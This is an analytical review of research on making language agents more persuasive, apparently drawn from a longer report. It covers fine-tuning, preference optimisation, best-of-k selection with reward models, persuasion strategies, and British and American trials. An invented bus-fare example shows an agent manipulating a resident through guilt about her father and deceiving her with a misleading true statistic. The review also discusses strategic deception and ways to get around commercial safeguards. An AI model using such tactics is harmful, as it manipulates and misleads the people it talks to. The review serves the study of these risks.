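# Which training methods and agent designs make language agents more persuasive or deceptive

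## What is compared and how influence and deception are measured

A language agent is a program that uses a large language model to pursue a goal over several turns of text. It can ask for donations, argue for a policy, or play a game in which it must hide which team it is on. To succeed at such tasks, the agent has to change the belief or decision of a listener, who may be a person or another model. Developers can make an agent more influential by training its model further or by changing the other parts of the agent. Researchers compare these two approaches. They also study how much of the influence depends on deception and whether some kinds of training produce unintended deception.

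### The model and the design around it

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model as a probability distribution over the next token (a word or part of a word), given the tokens before it. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine this distribution. On its own, the model keeps nothing between calls and can only output text, so developers add a memory, a set of actions the agent may take and a procedure for choosing among them.

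Engineers call this added layer the scaffold or the harness. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", and *SIA* (2026) uses both words for every part of the agent that is fixed code rather than model output. Some authors use "scaffold" for what developers assemble beforehand and "harness" for the software that runs it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) drops that distinction because a running agent keeps reassembling its own instructions. This report uses "design" for the whole layer: instructions, memory, tools, planning steps, data about the listener, and speed.

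It matters whether an agent's instructions or its weights were changed, because more people can change the instructions. Anyone who can write to a model can do that, whereas changing the weights takes data and either the weights themselves or a provider's fine-tuning service. The distinction also matters for interpreting results, because if a newly trained agent has better instructions than the old one, comparing the two cannot show whether the training or the instructions caused a difference.

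### How training changes a persuader

In an invented example, a city is considering free buses funded by higher parking charges, and an agent must persuade a resident who drives to work and doubts the plan. The agent's model has already learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. All later training is called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify.

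Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples. Developers collect conversations in which residents came to support free buses, then adjust the model's weights to make the persuader's words in those conversations more probable. Training minimises −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎), where π is the probability the model gives to each token yₜ of the example reply, given the conversation x and the reply's earlier tokens. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total, and one with probability 0.05 adds 3.0. The model learns whatever patterns the examples contain, so if the successful persuaders tended to open with a joke, it learns to do that as well as to make their argument. The data include no examples of replies to avoid.

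Preference optimisation supplies that missing contrast. It trains directly on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one marked better than the other. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, made such pairs from arguments for the same claim: the argument after which a reader's agreement rose more was the winner, and they kept a pair only if the two rises differed by more than two points. Their objective, a variant called identity preference optimisation, is a squared gap:

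(log[π(winner)/π₀(winner)] − log[π(loser)/π₀(loser)] − 1/(2τ))²

Here π₀ is the model before this stage. The first two terms measure how much the log-odds of the winning reply over the losing one have increased from π₀ to the new model, and 1/(2τ) is the target for that increase. With τ at 0.5 the target is 1, so the odds should grow by a factor of about 2.7 and no further. A larger τ keeps the model closer to π₀.

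Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The agent talks to many residents, each conversation gets a score, and training makes the choices in high-scoring conversations more likely. The score could be the change in a resident's agreement, or whether she signed a petition. Because the model generates its own attempts, it can find tactics that no transcript contained. Jones and Bergen (2024) warn in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* that these tactics might exploit weaknesses in people's judgement that the developers do not understand. A reward based only on the change in agreement is also the same whether a sound argument or a false one persuaded the resident.

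Asking a real resident after every attempt is slow, so developers often train a second model as a substitute. This reward model takes the conversation so far and a candidate reply as input and returns a score, for instance the predicted change in the resident's agreement. Developers train it on earlier conversations with recorded outcomes. Lambert calls such a signal "at best a proxy objective", prone to over-optimisation. If an agent is trained hard enough against the score, it will find replies that the reward model scores too highly. For example, if residents in the earlier conversations shifted their views more after longer replies, the score may keep rising with length well past the point where real residents stop reading.

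A reward model can also help without further training of the persuader. In best-of-k selection, the agent drafts k replies to the resident's last message, the reward model scores them, and the agent sends the one with the highest score. If the scores of independent drafts follow a bell curve, the best of 12 is on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 20 about 1.9, so extra drafts soon add little. A higher score makes the reply more persuasive only to the extent that the reward model correctly predicts the resident's response, and selection has little effect when the drafts are nearly identical. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which used the method in large political experiments, counts it as post-training. It could also be classed as agent design, because it leaves the persuader's weights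 unchanged and operators can add it to a model whose weights they cannot access.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and error

Persuasion is changing a listener's belief or decision through communication, whether truthful or not. Some writers reserve the word for open, reasoned argument. Jones and Bergen prefer the wider sense, partly because a person or system told to change minds will probably mix fair and unfair methods.

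Suppose the resident asks whether free buses would reduce traffic. The agent's instructions include figures from a neighbouring city that abolished fares. Bus journeys there rose by 40 per cent in a year, mostly among people who used to walk or cycle, and car traffic hardly changed. The agent could persuade her by open argument, reporting that traffic there hardly changed and arguing that the better reason for the policy is the money it saves families without a car. She can check this, and if she changes her mind, she knows why.

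Or the agent could ignore her question. She mentioned earlier that she feels guilty about her father, who no longer drives and sees few people. Whenever she hesitates, the agent asks her to picture him alone at home. It can do this without saying anything false. Jones and Bergen would call this manipulation, which they define as covert influence that exploits a vulnerability in someone's decision-making.

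In a third version, the agent answers that bus journeys next door rose by 40 per cent in a year. This is true, but it suggests to a resident who asked about traffic that drivers switched to the bus, which the agent's own figures contradict. Deception means causing a false belief in a listener because the belief serves the speaker's goal or because training rewarded causing it, so this reply is deceptive just as an invented statistic would be.

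If the agent's instructions did not include the figures, it might answer a question about traffic by saying that traffic next door fell by 12 per cent, a plausible number with no source. Such fabrications are common in language models and are called hallucinations. The resident is misinformed, but this may be plain error. One way to find out is to have the same model argue against free buses, or only inform, and see whether it still gives the 12 per cent figure. Jones and Bergen reserve "strategic deception" for systems that can produce the true answer but selectively give a false one when rewards or instructions favour it. They use "deception" more broadly to include hallucination, so the word in a paper's title does not show whether its experiments measured strategic deception or hallucination.

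Comparing a model's answers under different instructions can miss a falsehood if training rewarded it so consistently that the model repeats it under any instructions. In that case, only a comparison with the model before that training can show where the falsehood came from. Neither comparison requires a view on whether language models have beliefs or intentions, which philosophers dispute.

Researchers who want numbers often count fact-checkable claims, meaning statements in a conversation that someone could check for truth, such as "bus journeys rose by 40 per cent" but not "buses ought to be free". Hackenburg and colleagues gave each claim an accuracy score from 0 to 100 and treated anything above 50 as accurate. Such scores measure how much false material reaches listeners, but they are a poor count of deceptions because they include honest mistakes and miss misleading replies made up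 of true claims.

### Opinion shift and the control group

Asking people whether a conversation changed their minds is a misleading way to measure persuasion, because people tend to report their current opinion instead of how it changed. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) illustrates this with a 2017 poll in Alabama, in which 29 per cent of voters said that allegations of sexual misconduct against the Senate candidate Roy Moore made them more likely to support him. Graham and Coppock interpret many of these answers as meaning that the voters supported him anyway.

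Researchers want to measure the difference between a person's opinion after the conversation, Y(1), and the opinion the same person would have held without it, Y(0). They can't observe both, but they can estimate the average difference by randomly assigning some people to a control group that has no persuasive conversation. The control group's average opinion estimates what the others would have thought on average without the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues accordingly define the persuasive effect as the difference in mean opinion afterwards between people who talked with the persuader and a control group.

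In the bus example, suppose researchers randomly assign 3,000 residents to three groups of 1,000 and ask each resident twice, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much they agree that buses should be free.

| Group | Mean before | Mean after | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, no persuasive conversation | 50 | 51 | (baseline) |
| Original agent | 50 | 57 | 57 − 51 = 6 points |
| Agent after further training | 50 | 60 | 60 − 51 = 9 points |

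A relative gain in persuasiveness means little unless the reader knows the effect it started from. If training raises an agent's effect from 6 percentage points to 9, the gain is 3 points, or 50 per cent. A rise from 1 point to 1.5 is also a 50 per cent gain, but hardly anyone would notice it, while a rise from 20 to 30 would be alarming.

A study without the control group would have reported shifts of 7 and 10 points, which include drift that the agents didn't cause. The survey itself can cause some of that drift. *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* reports evidence from two survey experiments that asking the same people before and after enlarges the measured shift, apparently because the second question lets them revise their answers. Comparing the two agents only with each other would give the correct difference of 3 points, but wouldn't show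 whether either agent changed anyone's opinion. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* makes this distinction between the relative persuasiveness of two messages and the absolute persuasiveness of one.

An average effect of 9 points could mean that every resident moved by 9, or that a quarter of them moved by 36 and the rest not at all. It also doesn't mean that 9% of votes changed, because a resident who goes from 20 to 29 still opposes free buses. A rating taken minutes after the conversation cannot show what she will think next month, so measuring that takes a second survey.

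### Choices, approvals, votes and ratings

A donation or a signature is closer to what a campaigner cares about than a stated opinion, and it requires money or commitment from the listener. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes attitudes, intentions and behaviour as outcomes that differ in how close they come to a real change in what people do. Studies of donations or signatures need a control group as much as studies of opinions do, since some people would have given or signed anyway. These actions are also weak evidence of belief, because someone may donate a pound to end an awkward conversation.

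Approval of wrong answers is measured in a different setting, where people judge whether a model's answers to questions are right. The researcher knows the correct answers and counts how many wrong ones the judges accept. If judges accept 40 of 100 wrong answers from a model before training and 60 of 100 afterwards, the model has become better at getting its mistakes past people, regardless of any change in its accuracy. This is direct evidence of false belief in listeners, which an opinion scale on free buses cannot provide. It does not by itself show how the model did it, since fluent writing, selective evidence and answers that are harder to check could all produce the same rise.

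In hidden-role games such as Werewolf, some players conceal their team and everyone argues before a vote. Researchers can count the votes that shift after an agent speaks, or the games it wins. The game assigns each player a role, so a false claim about that role is easy to identify. But players expect lies and the rules permit them, and wins also depend on teammates and luck.

The easiest measure is to show people a text and ask how persuasive it seems. This perceived persuasion differs from actual persuasion, the change in opinion, which is what Dalmiere and colleagues say they measure. Researchers disagree about whether perceived persuasion can stand in for actual persuasion. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.41 between ratings and attitudes and took it as support for using ratings. Critics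 answer that such correlations compare people, while ratings are used to choose between texts. Even if the readers who rate a text highly are the ones it moves, text A could average 7 out of 10 and shift opinion by two points while text B averages 6 and shifts it by four. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* sets out this objection and then cites newer evidence against it, including a study in which vaping-prevention adverts that seemed more persuasive at the start left participants less susceptible to vaping much later. Ratings are reasonable grounds for choosing which texts to test, but they do not measure the size of an effect in percentage points.

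### When the listener is a model

Any of these measures can use a language model as the listener. Model listeners are cheap and don't get tired, and researchers can choose exactly what information to give them. They are also useful for training, since reinforcement learning may need far more conversations than researchers could run with people.

Models seem to change their stated views for different reasons than people do. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark the replies that changed it. They gave eight models 3,016 pairs of replies, one that had changed the poster's view and one that had not, and asked each model, playing the original poster, whether each reply would change its view. The models' agreement with the real posters ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, on a scale where 0 is chance and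 1 is perfect. The posters responded more to replies that brought in new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. Some of the disagreement must come from the task, because a human stranger guessing from the text alone would make mistakes too. But the models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people, so averaging across more models would not remove the error.

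Some evidence supports using models in place of human listeners. Jones and Bergen cite work in which models' judgements of persuasiveness correlated fairly well with human ones, and in Chen and colleagues' data both human and model listeners favoured longer replies and replies with links. A model listener can probably distinguish a weak argument from a developed one, but it is much less reliable on finer differences between two competent persuaders. Training a persuader against a model listener adds the risk that the persuader may improve by fitting that listener's quirks. Model listeners can also be too easy to persuade. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) cites earlier findings that models gradually give way under repeated appeals.

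An artificial listener can also make a persuader look weaker than it is. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's model o3 on a simple program that responded only to relevant facts, on people playing the program's role, and on people with their own opinions. With the program, o3 excelled when it could see the listener's knowledge and values. When it had to discover them, it did no better than chance, while human persuaders did moderately well. With people as listeners, o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, significantly so when it could see the listener's knowledge and values. Testing o3 only on the program, with that information hidden, would have suggested that human persuaders would do better with people too.

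## Experiments with people: training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues trained language models to persuade and then had them talk with people about politics. The three studies, published in *Science* in December 2025, ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and used 19 models and 707 political positions. All the participants were adults in the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys.

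### Conversations about 707 political positions

Each participant received one position at random, for example that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They rated it on three scales from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Then they talked with a model for two to ten turns and rated the position again on the same scales. The model's instructions were to persuade the participant of the position without revealing that aim, though the consent form had mentioned that an AI model might be involved. Most people in the control group chatted with a model about a harmless subject such as cats, dogs or office work.

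Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the persuasive conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The measured effects therefore come from fairly long conversations with willing participants. Hackenburg and colleagues think that getting people to have such conversations may be the main obstacle to using these models for persuasion outside a survey, where few people volunteer for a long political discussion with a machine.

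In a July 2025 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues reported 76,977 participants. That figure is the sum of the three studies (29,560, 27,605 and 19,812), and many people took part in more than one. In the supplement to the *Science* version, the researchers counted 42,357 different people by Prolific account. Random assignment within each study keeps the comparisons fair despite the repeats. But everyone learned in a debriefing that the researchers were testing whether a model could change their mind, so returning participants may have been warier than new ones.

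Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. A message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 2.9 points more. Among those who answered a second survey a month later, the conversation's effect had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, and the message's from 6.1 to 3.0. So more than a third of the conversation's effect lasted, but almost none of its lead over the message did. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the gains from persuasion training only straight after the conversation, so these studies don't show whether those gains would last any better.

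### Copying successful conversations and choosing the best reply

Study 2, the main comparison of training methods, used two sizes of Llama 3.1, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download and change. One has 8 billion weights and the other has 405 billion. After both had the same general training in conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues tested each size in four versions: without persuasion training, with supervised fine-tuning, with best-of-k selection, and with both methods.

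To find examples of successful persuasion for fine-tuning, the researchers took the conversations from Study 1 and dropped those by models that had moved people less than GPT-4o's written message did. They then predicted each remaining participant's final opinion from the opening opinion, the issue and facts such as age and party, and kept the quarter of conversations in which the final opinion most exceeded the prediction. They trained the Llama models to imitate 9,270 of these conversations.

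The reward model was a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 56,283 conversations from Study 1. Each conversation was cut off after every turn, so the model learned to predict from an unfinished conversation how far the participant's opinion would move by the end. It was also trained to predict the participant's next message and ratings, which helped prevent overfitting. In Study 2, it chose each reply from 12 drafts.

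The effects in percentage points, compared with the control group, were as follows:

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| No persuasion training | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Best of 12 replies | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| Both | 9.1 | 9.9 |

Across both sizes, selection added 2.32 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.89 to 2.75. Fine-tuning added 0.26 points, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.69, so it may have added nothing.

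The estimate for fine-tuning, unlike the one for selection, compares models with different instructions. In most of the study's conversations, the model's instructions included one of eight persuasion strategies, drawn at random. The supplement lists these strategies only for the versions without fine-tuning, and the sample sizes in its tables are consistent with this. In Study 2, the eight strategies together did about half a point better on average than a bare instruction to be persuasive. If the fine-tuned models had only the bare instruction, fine-tuning may have added closer to 0.7 points than 0.26. That would still be less than a third of the gain from selection.

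Hackenburg and colleagues report in their abstract that post-training increased persuasiveness "by as much as 51%". They don't name the comparison, but the figure matches the result for the small Llama model, the weaker of the two. Selection raised that model's effect from 5.93 points to 8.97, a gain of three points, or 51 per cent. The same method raised the large model's effect by 28 per cent.

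With selection, the small Llama model was about as persuasive as the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, which moved people's opinions by 8.6 points in the same study. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. The experiment supports this only in part, because the reward model that scored every draft was itself a commercial model, a fine-tuned GPT-4o running on OpenAI's service. Someone who wanted to avoid OpenAI would have to build the reward model from an open model, and would also need tens of thousands of recorded conversations with opinions measured before and after. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether an open reward model would choose drafts equally well.

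### How much selection can add

Selection improved commercial models much less. In Study 2, it changed the average effect of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 by −0.08 points. In Study 3, where the persuader drafted 20 replies each time, it added 0.80 points for GPT-4.5, xAI's Grok-3 and two releases of GPT-4o. The first estimate is imprecise, and its range (−1.05 to 0.88) includes the second. The precision-weighted average of the two is 0.63 points, added to an effect of 9.8 points without selection.

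A little arithmetic shows what could cause the difference. Suppose that the drafts of a reply differ in how far they would really move the listener, and that these true effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the reward model's scores have a correlation of r with the true effects, then a draft that scores one standard deviation above average is on average only r standard deviations better in truth. The expected gain per reply is therefore

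r × mₖ × σ

where mₖ is the average lead of the highest score among k drafts, in standard deviations: 1.63 for 12 drafts and 1.87 for 20. A conversation in these studies contained about seven replies by the model. If their effects simply add up, the gain for the whole conversation is seven times as large. The values of r and σ in this table are invented:

| Correlation r | Spread σ, in points | Drafts | Gain per reply | Gain over seven replies |
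|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 12 | 0.81 | 5.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 12 | 0.33 | 2.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 20 | 0.11 | 0.8 |
| 0.12 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.11 | 0.8 |

With a correlation of 0.4 and a spread of half a point, the formula gives roughly the gain of the Llama models. The chosen reply needs to be only a third of a point better than an average draft, because the advantage builds up over the conversation. A smaller spread could explain the gain of the commercial models in Study 3, but a worse reward model could explain it equally well.

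Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the cause is the smaller spread among drafts. Developers train commercial models heavily to answer consistently, so 20 drafts from one of them may be nearly identical. The researchers cite how much the reward model's scores varied for each persuader, but this evidence is ambiguous because a reward model that couldn't tell good drafts from bad ones would also give them similar scores. The August 2024 release of GPT-4o provides better evidence. It produced roughly half of the reward model's training conversations, so its drafts should have been the easiest to judge. Yet selection raised its effect in Study 3 by only 0.27 points, the smallest gain of the four models. An unfamiliar style wouldn't explain this small gain, so similar drafts are the better explanation.

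The number of drafts matters much less than either r or σ. Going from 12 drafts to 20 increases the gain by about 15 per cent, and doubling the gain achieved with 12 would take roughly a thousand drafts. Making the drafts more varied would help an operator more. In the experiments, all the drafts for one message followed the same persuasion strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues expect a larger gain from choosing among drafts with different strategies, so they regard their result as a lower bound on what the method can do.

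### Model size and two releases of GPT-4o

The same experiments tested whether bigger models persuade better. Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the computation used in its initial training. For the open models, their figures equal six operations per weight for each token of training text, so a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens comes to 7.2 × 10²³ operations. For the commercial models, they had to rely mostly on estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation.

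Ten open models had identical training in conversation, so they provide the cleanest test of how scale affects persuasion. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, moved people by 1.2 points and the largest by 8.7. In a linear fit, persuasion rises by 1.83 points for every tenfold increase in computation. Including the commercial models lowers this to 1.59 (interval 1.07 to 2.13). For the commercial models alone it is 0.32, but the interval of −1.18 to 1.85 is too wide to tell whether scale matters among them. GPT-3.5 and the August 2024 GPT-4o were equally persuasive in Study 2, although GPT-4o is estimated to have used about 15 times as much computation.

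Hackenburg and colleagues use the line to predict that a model with ten times the computation of the leading models of early 2025 would gain 1.59 points, and one with a hundred times would gain 3.19. These predictions assume that the line stays straight. If it flattens, as results from the Llama family suggest it may, the predictions are too high. From 8 to 70 billion weights, computation grew about ninefold and the effect rose by 2.7 points. From 70 to 405 billion, computation grew almost sixfold and the effect rose by only 0.75. The researchers tried a curve, but kept the line because the curve wasn't significantly better at predicting models left out of the fit.

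They then compare these gains with the difference between two releases of GPT-4o. Without selection, the March 2025 release was 3.15 points more persuasive than the August 2024 release, so the newer training added about as much as the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computation. Across all the Study 3 conversations, the difference was 3.50 points, which is more than the predicted gain, but about half of those conversations used selection and the prediction is based only on models without it. The March 2025 release was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, both of which are probably much larger.

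The cause of the gap is harder to establish. Hackenburg and colleagues assume that the two releases are the same size and differ only in post-training, but OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained either of them, and the computation figure for both is a single outside estimate. Even if the assumption is right, OpenAI may have changed the model's tone, the length of its answers or how readily it cites facts during post-training. The newer release did make many more factual claims when told to argue from information. Nothing in the study suggests that OpenAI wanted a more persuasive model. The comparison is good evidence that a developer can change a model's persuasiveness by several points through ordinary updates, perhaps without noticing. It doesn't identify a method that others could copy, and it can't show that post-training generally matters more than size, because it covers only one pair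 of releases, the pair with the largest such gap in the study.

### A smaller trial with written arguments

Dalmiere and colleagues also trained a model to persuade people and found a more favourable result for fine-tuning. They recruited 835 adults in the United States through Prolific and randomly assigned them to five groups. Everyone read a short text on each of ten issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico or the future of the penny, and rated their agreement just before and after each text. Participants did not converse with the models, but the models had information about them, including age, education, political orientation and a personal value.

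Three of the groups read texts from successive training stages of one model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The researchers first made the model compliant, then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic, and finally applied preference optimisation using pairs of arguments from the same dataset. The fourth group read texts by GPT-4, and the fifth read neutral texts.

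| Text | Readers | Mean change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 156 | 0.056 |
| Compliant model | 164 | 0.103 |
| The same after persuasive fine-tuning | 175 | 0.178 |
| The same after preference optimisation as well | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

Dalmiere and colleagues describe their measure only as a continuous Likert scale, so these changes can't be converted into the percentage points used in the British studies. They compare groups with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation among individuals. Fine-tuning raised the average change by 0.076, and readers' changes had a standard deviation of about 0.25, which gives a d of 0.30. Preference optimisation then increased the average change by a further d of 0.03.

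The second result is less conclusive than it looks. With about 175 readers in each group, the 95 per cent interval around 0.03 runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.2. Preference optimisation could have had a good part of the effect that fine-tuning had without the trial detecting it, and Dalmiere and colleagues warn that they haven't shown the two stages to be equivalent. The training pairs also contained hardly any new text, because the model had already been trained to imitate arguments from the dataset. They added only the information about which argument had moved its readers more. Pairs of new arguments might have taught the model more.

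Neither team trained a persuader by reinforcement learning. Hackenburg and colleagues used their reward model only to choose among the persuader's draft replies. They did not train the persuader on the reward model's scores, so it could send only replies it would have drafted without the reward model.

### Why the two trials disagree about fine-tuning

The models in the two trials started from different levels. Before any persuasion training, the Llama models in the British study already moved people by six to eight points, while the compliant model in the American trial was only slightly more persuasive than neutral text. Fine-tuning on written arguments may have taught the compliant model to argue competently, which the Llama models could already do. If so, the two results don't conflict, because fine-tuning helps a poor persuader catch up but adds little to a fairly good one. The British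 figures fit this explanation, since the small model gained 0.8 points from fine-tuning and the large one 0.2, though a difference that small could easily be chance.

The training examples also differed. Anthropic's dataset consists of arguments about particular claims, and Dalmiere and colleagues used them for fine-tuning without selecting the most successful. Hackenburg and colleagues did select successful conversations, but one person's change of opinion is a poor guide to the quality of a conversation. Judging by the standard errors in the supplement, participants' final opinions differed from what their opening opinions predicted by about 15 points (one standard deviation). If real differences between conversations had a standard deviation of 2 points, they would account for less than 2 per cent of the variance (2²/15²). The best quarter of conversations would beat the prediction by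 an average of 19 points, but only about a third of a point would be due to what the persuader wrote. The rest would come from participants who were changing their minds anyway or who moved the slider carelessly.

A model that copied such conversations perfectly would gain about 0.3 points, close to the study's 0.26. The 2-point figure is a guess, but the problem remains for any plausible value. The reward model learned from equally noisy data and still worked. It trained on many more conversations, including the failures, so it could learn which features go with larger shifts on average. The persuader then benefited from that knowledge at every turn.

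Differences in instructions may have distorted both results in opposite directions. In the British study, the fine-tuned models weren't given the strategies that the others received, which probably made fine-tuning look worse. In the American trial, the compliant model was trained with an instruction to give its opinion of the user's text, while the later stages were trained with an instruction to make the text more persuasive. If the models wrote the test arguments under those same instructions, some of the d of 0.30 came from the instructions rather than the training.

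The sizes of the effects are also hard to compare. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the 2.32-point gain from best-of-12 selection is a d of about 0.15, which seems to be only half the gain from fine-tuning in the American trial. But Dalmiere and colleagues averaged each reader's changes over ten issues before calculating d. Averaging cancels some of the random variation, which reduces the standard deviation and so increases d for the same change in opinion. For a single issue, their d could be as low as 0.1.

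### GPT-4 and the neutral text

In the American trial, GPT-4 persuaded no better than neutral text, even though it was told to persuade and had information about each reader. In the British studies, a single message written by the later GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points.

The neutral texts explain some of this. Each was a single sentence stating the position, such as "The penny should stay in circulation," and readers moved slightly towards the position, by 0.056. A control group that reads the claim is harder to beat than one that chats about an unrelated topic such as cats. Still, GPT-4 wrote whole arguments, and it would be surprising if they were no more persuasive than a bare assertion. Chance is also unlikely to fully explain the result, because the trial was large enough to rule out an advantage for GPT-4 of more than about 0.04, while the fine-tuned Llama model had an advantage of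 0.12.

The experiment was able to detect persuasion, since the fine-tuned model did move readers under the same conditions. GPT-4's texts were probably weak in this particular setting. For instance, they may have been too balanced, or the instructions may not have suited the model. If so, the trial shows only that a small fine-tuned model beat one set of GPT-4 texts, not that it is more persuasive than GPT-4 in general.

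Another problem is that the study's supplementary regression is hard to reconcile with its group averages. Dalmiere and colleagues ran the regression to see whether the effects depended on readers' initial opinions. In the regression, GPT-4 beats the neutral text by 0.10 for readers with low initial agreement, 0.13 for those in the middle and 0.15 for those with high agreement, yet the average changes in the two groups were practically identical. Preference optimisation also makes the model less persuasive at all three levels in the regression, although the group averages show a tiny improvement. The researchers did not register their analysis plan in advance, and they acknowledge this as an oversight. The group averages are easier to check than the regression, and on that comparison fine-tuning helped and GPT-4 did not stand out from the single-sentence neutral text.

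## Experiments with people: instructions, personal data and number of claims

In the same British studies, Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly varied three things that an operator can change without retraining the model: its instructions, its data about the listener, and whether the listener can reply. Holding a conversation instead of sending one message added about three points to the persuasive effect, and instructing the model to give facts and evidence added about two. Personal data added less than half a point, which seems at odds with a well-known experiment in which GPT-4 debated people after being given their age, education and politics.

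### Conversations and written messages

Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations with 200-word messages, using GPT-4o in Study 1 and GPT-4.5 in Study 3. GPT-4.5's messages moved opinion by 6.9 points and its conversations by 3.6 points more (95 per cent interval 2.55 to 4.65). The researchers report the gains from conversation as 41 per cent for GPT-4o and 52 per cent for GPT-4.5. The GPT-4.5 figure matches their numbers, but GPT-4o's messages moved opinion by 6.05 points and its conversations by 2.94 points more, which would be a gain of 49 per cent.

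The conversations may have been more persuasive because the model could answer objections. But they also lasted nine minutes on average, while most people can read 200 words in about one, so participants who talked with the model met more arguments and spent longer thinking about the issue. Separating these explanations would require a third group that reads a text as long as a whole conversation, and neither study had one. An operator can conclude that a conversation persuades people more than a short message, at least on the day, but not how much of the advantage comes from the exchange itself.

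### Eight persuasion strategies

Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the model one of eight strategies at random. Six came from research on political persuasion, one allowed the model to mix the others as it liked, and a basic one was only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Under every strategy, the model also had to strengthen the views of participants who already agreed with the position it was arguing for.

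The table gives each strategy's effect relative to the basic instruction, first averaged over all the studies and then for Study 3 alone, which used only commercial models. The last column gives the average number of fact-checkable claims per conversation in Study 3.

| Strategy | Main instruction | All studies (points) | Study 3 (points) | Claims, Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with new facts, studies and expert opinion | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
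| Free mix | Choose among the other strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that similar or respected people agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell a personal, emotional story | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Tie the position to the user's own values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
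| Deep canvassing | Ask and listen first, argue later | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

The information strategy moved opinion by 10.60 points compared with the control group, 27 per cent more than the basic instruction, which moved it by 8.34. Even deep canvassing must have moved people by nearly seven points. An operator can therefore gain or lose almost four points by changing only a paragraph of instructions, more than the 2.3 points that best-of-12 selection added to the Llama models.

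The information strategy beat the basic instruction in every study, although the debate strategy did slightly better than the information strategy in the first conversation of Study 1. Letting the model choose its own mix of strategies worked less well than telling it to concentrate on information. The instructions for choosing a mix described the information strategy in full, so the models could have used it throughout. In Study 3, however, they made only a little over half as many claims as the models told to concentrate on information.

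The poor results for deep canvassing are surprising, because the method has a good record with human canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues took it from research that includes a doorstep experiment on reducing prejudice against transgender people. They suggest that listening may work less well from a machine, since people may think a machine has less empathy. The format could also explain the results. The model was instructed to draw out the user's views before offering any evidence, and conversations averaged only seven turns, so it had fewer turns for arguments than it did with other strategies. These models did badly with deep canvassing, but Hackenburg and colleagues stress that this doesn't show the method fails in general.

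The storytelling strategy told the model to begin with a story about someone it had recently spoken to online, which it would have had to invent if there had been no such conversation. On average, this strategy did no better than the basic instruction.

### The case for counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the strategies differ in persuasive effect largely because they give the listener different amounts of checkable information. To test this, they had GPT-4o extract every fact-checkable claim from 668,823 messages, and it found 466,769. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 of the messages, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87.

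The researchers then compared the average number of claims with the average opinion afterwards for each strategy in each set of conversations. Average opinion was 0.30 points higher for each additional claim (interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation was 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so the relationship could be anywhere from very weak to nearly perfect.

They also estimated how much of the difference between all their experimental conditions the claims could account for. A condition here is a particular combination of model, training, strategy and personalisation. They first predicted the number of claims from the condition, using a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. Then they measured how much this prediction improved a forecast of people's final opinions, and compared that with the improvement from a second forest that predicted opinion change directly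 from the condition:

share explained = (R² with claims − R² without) / (R² with the full condition − R² without)

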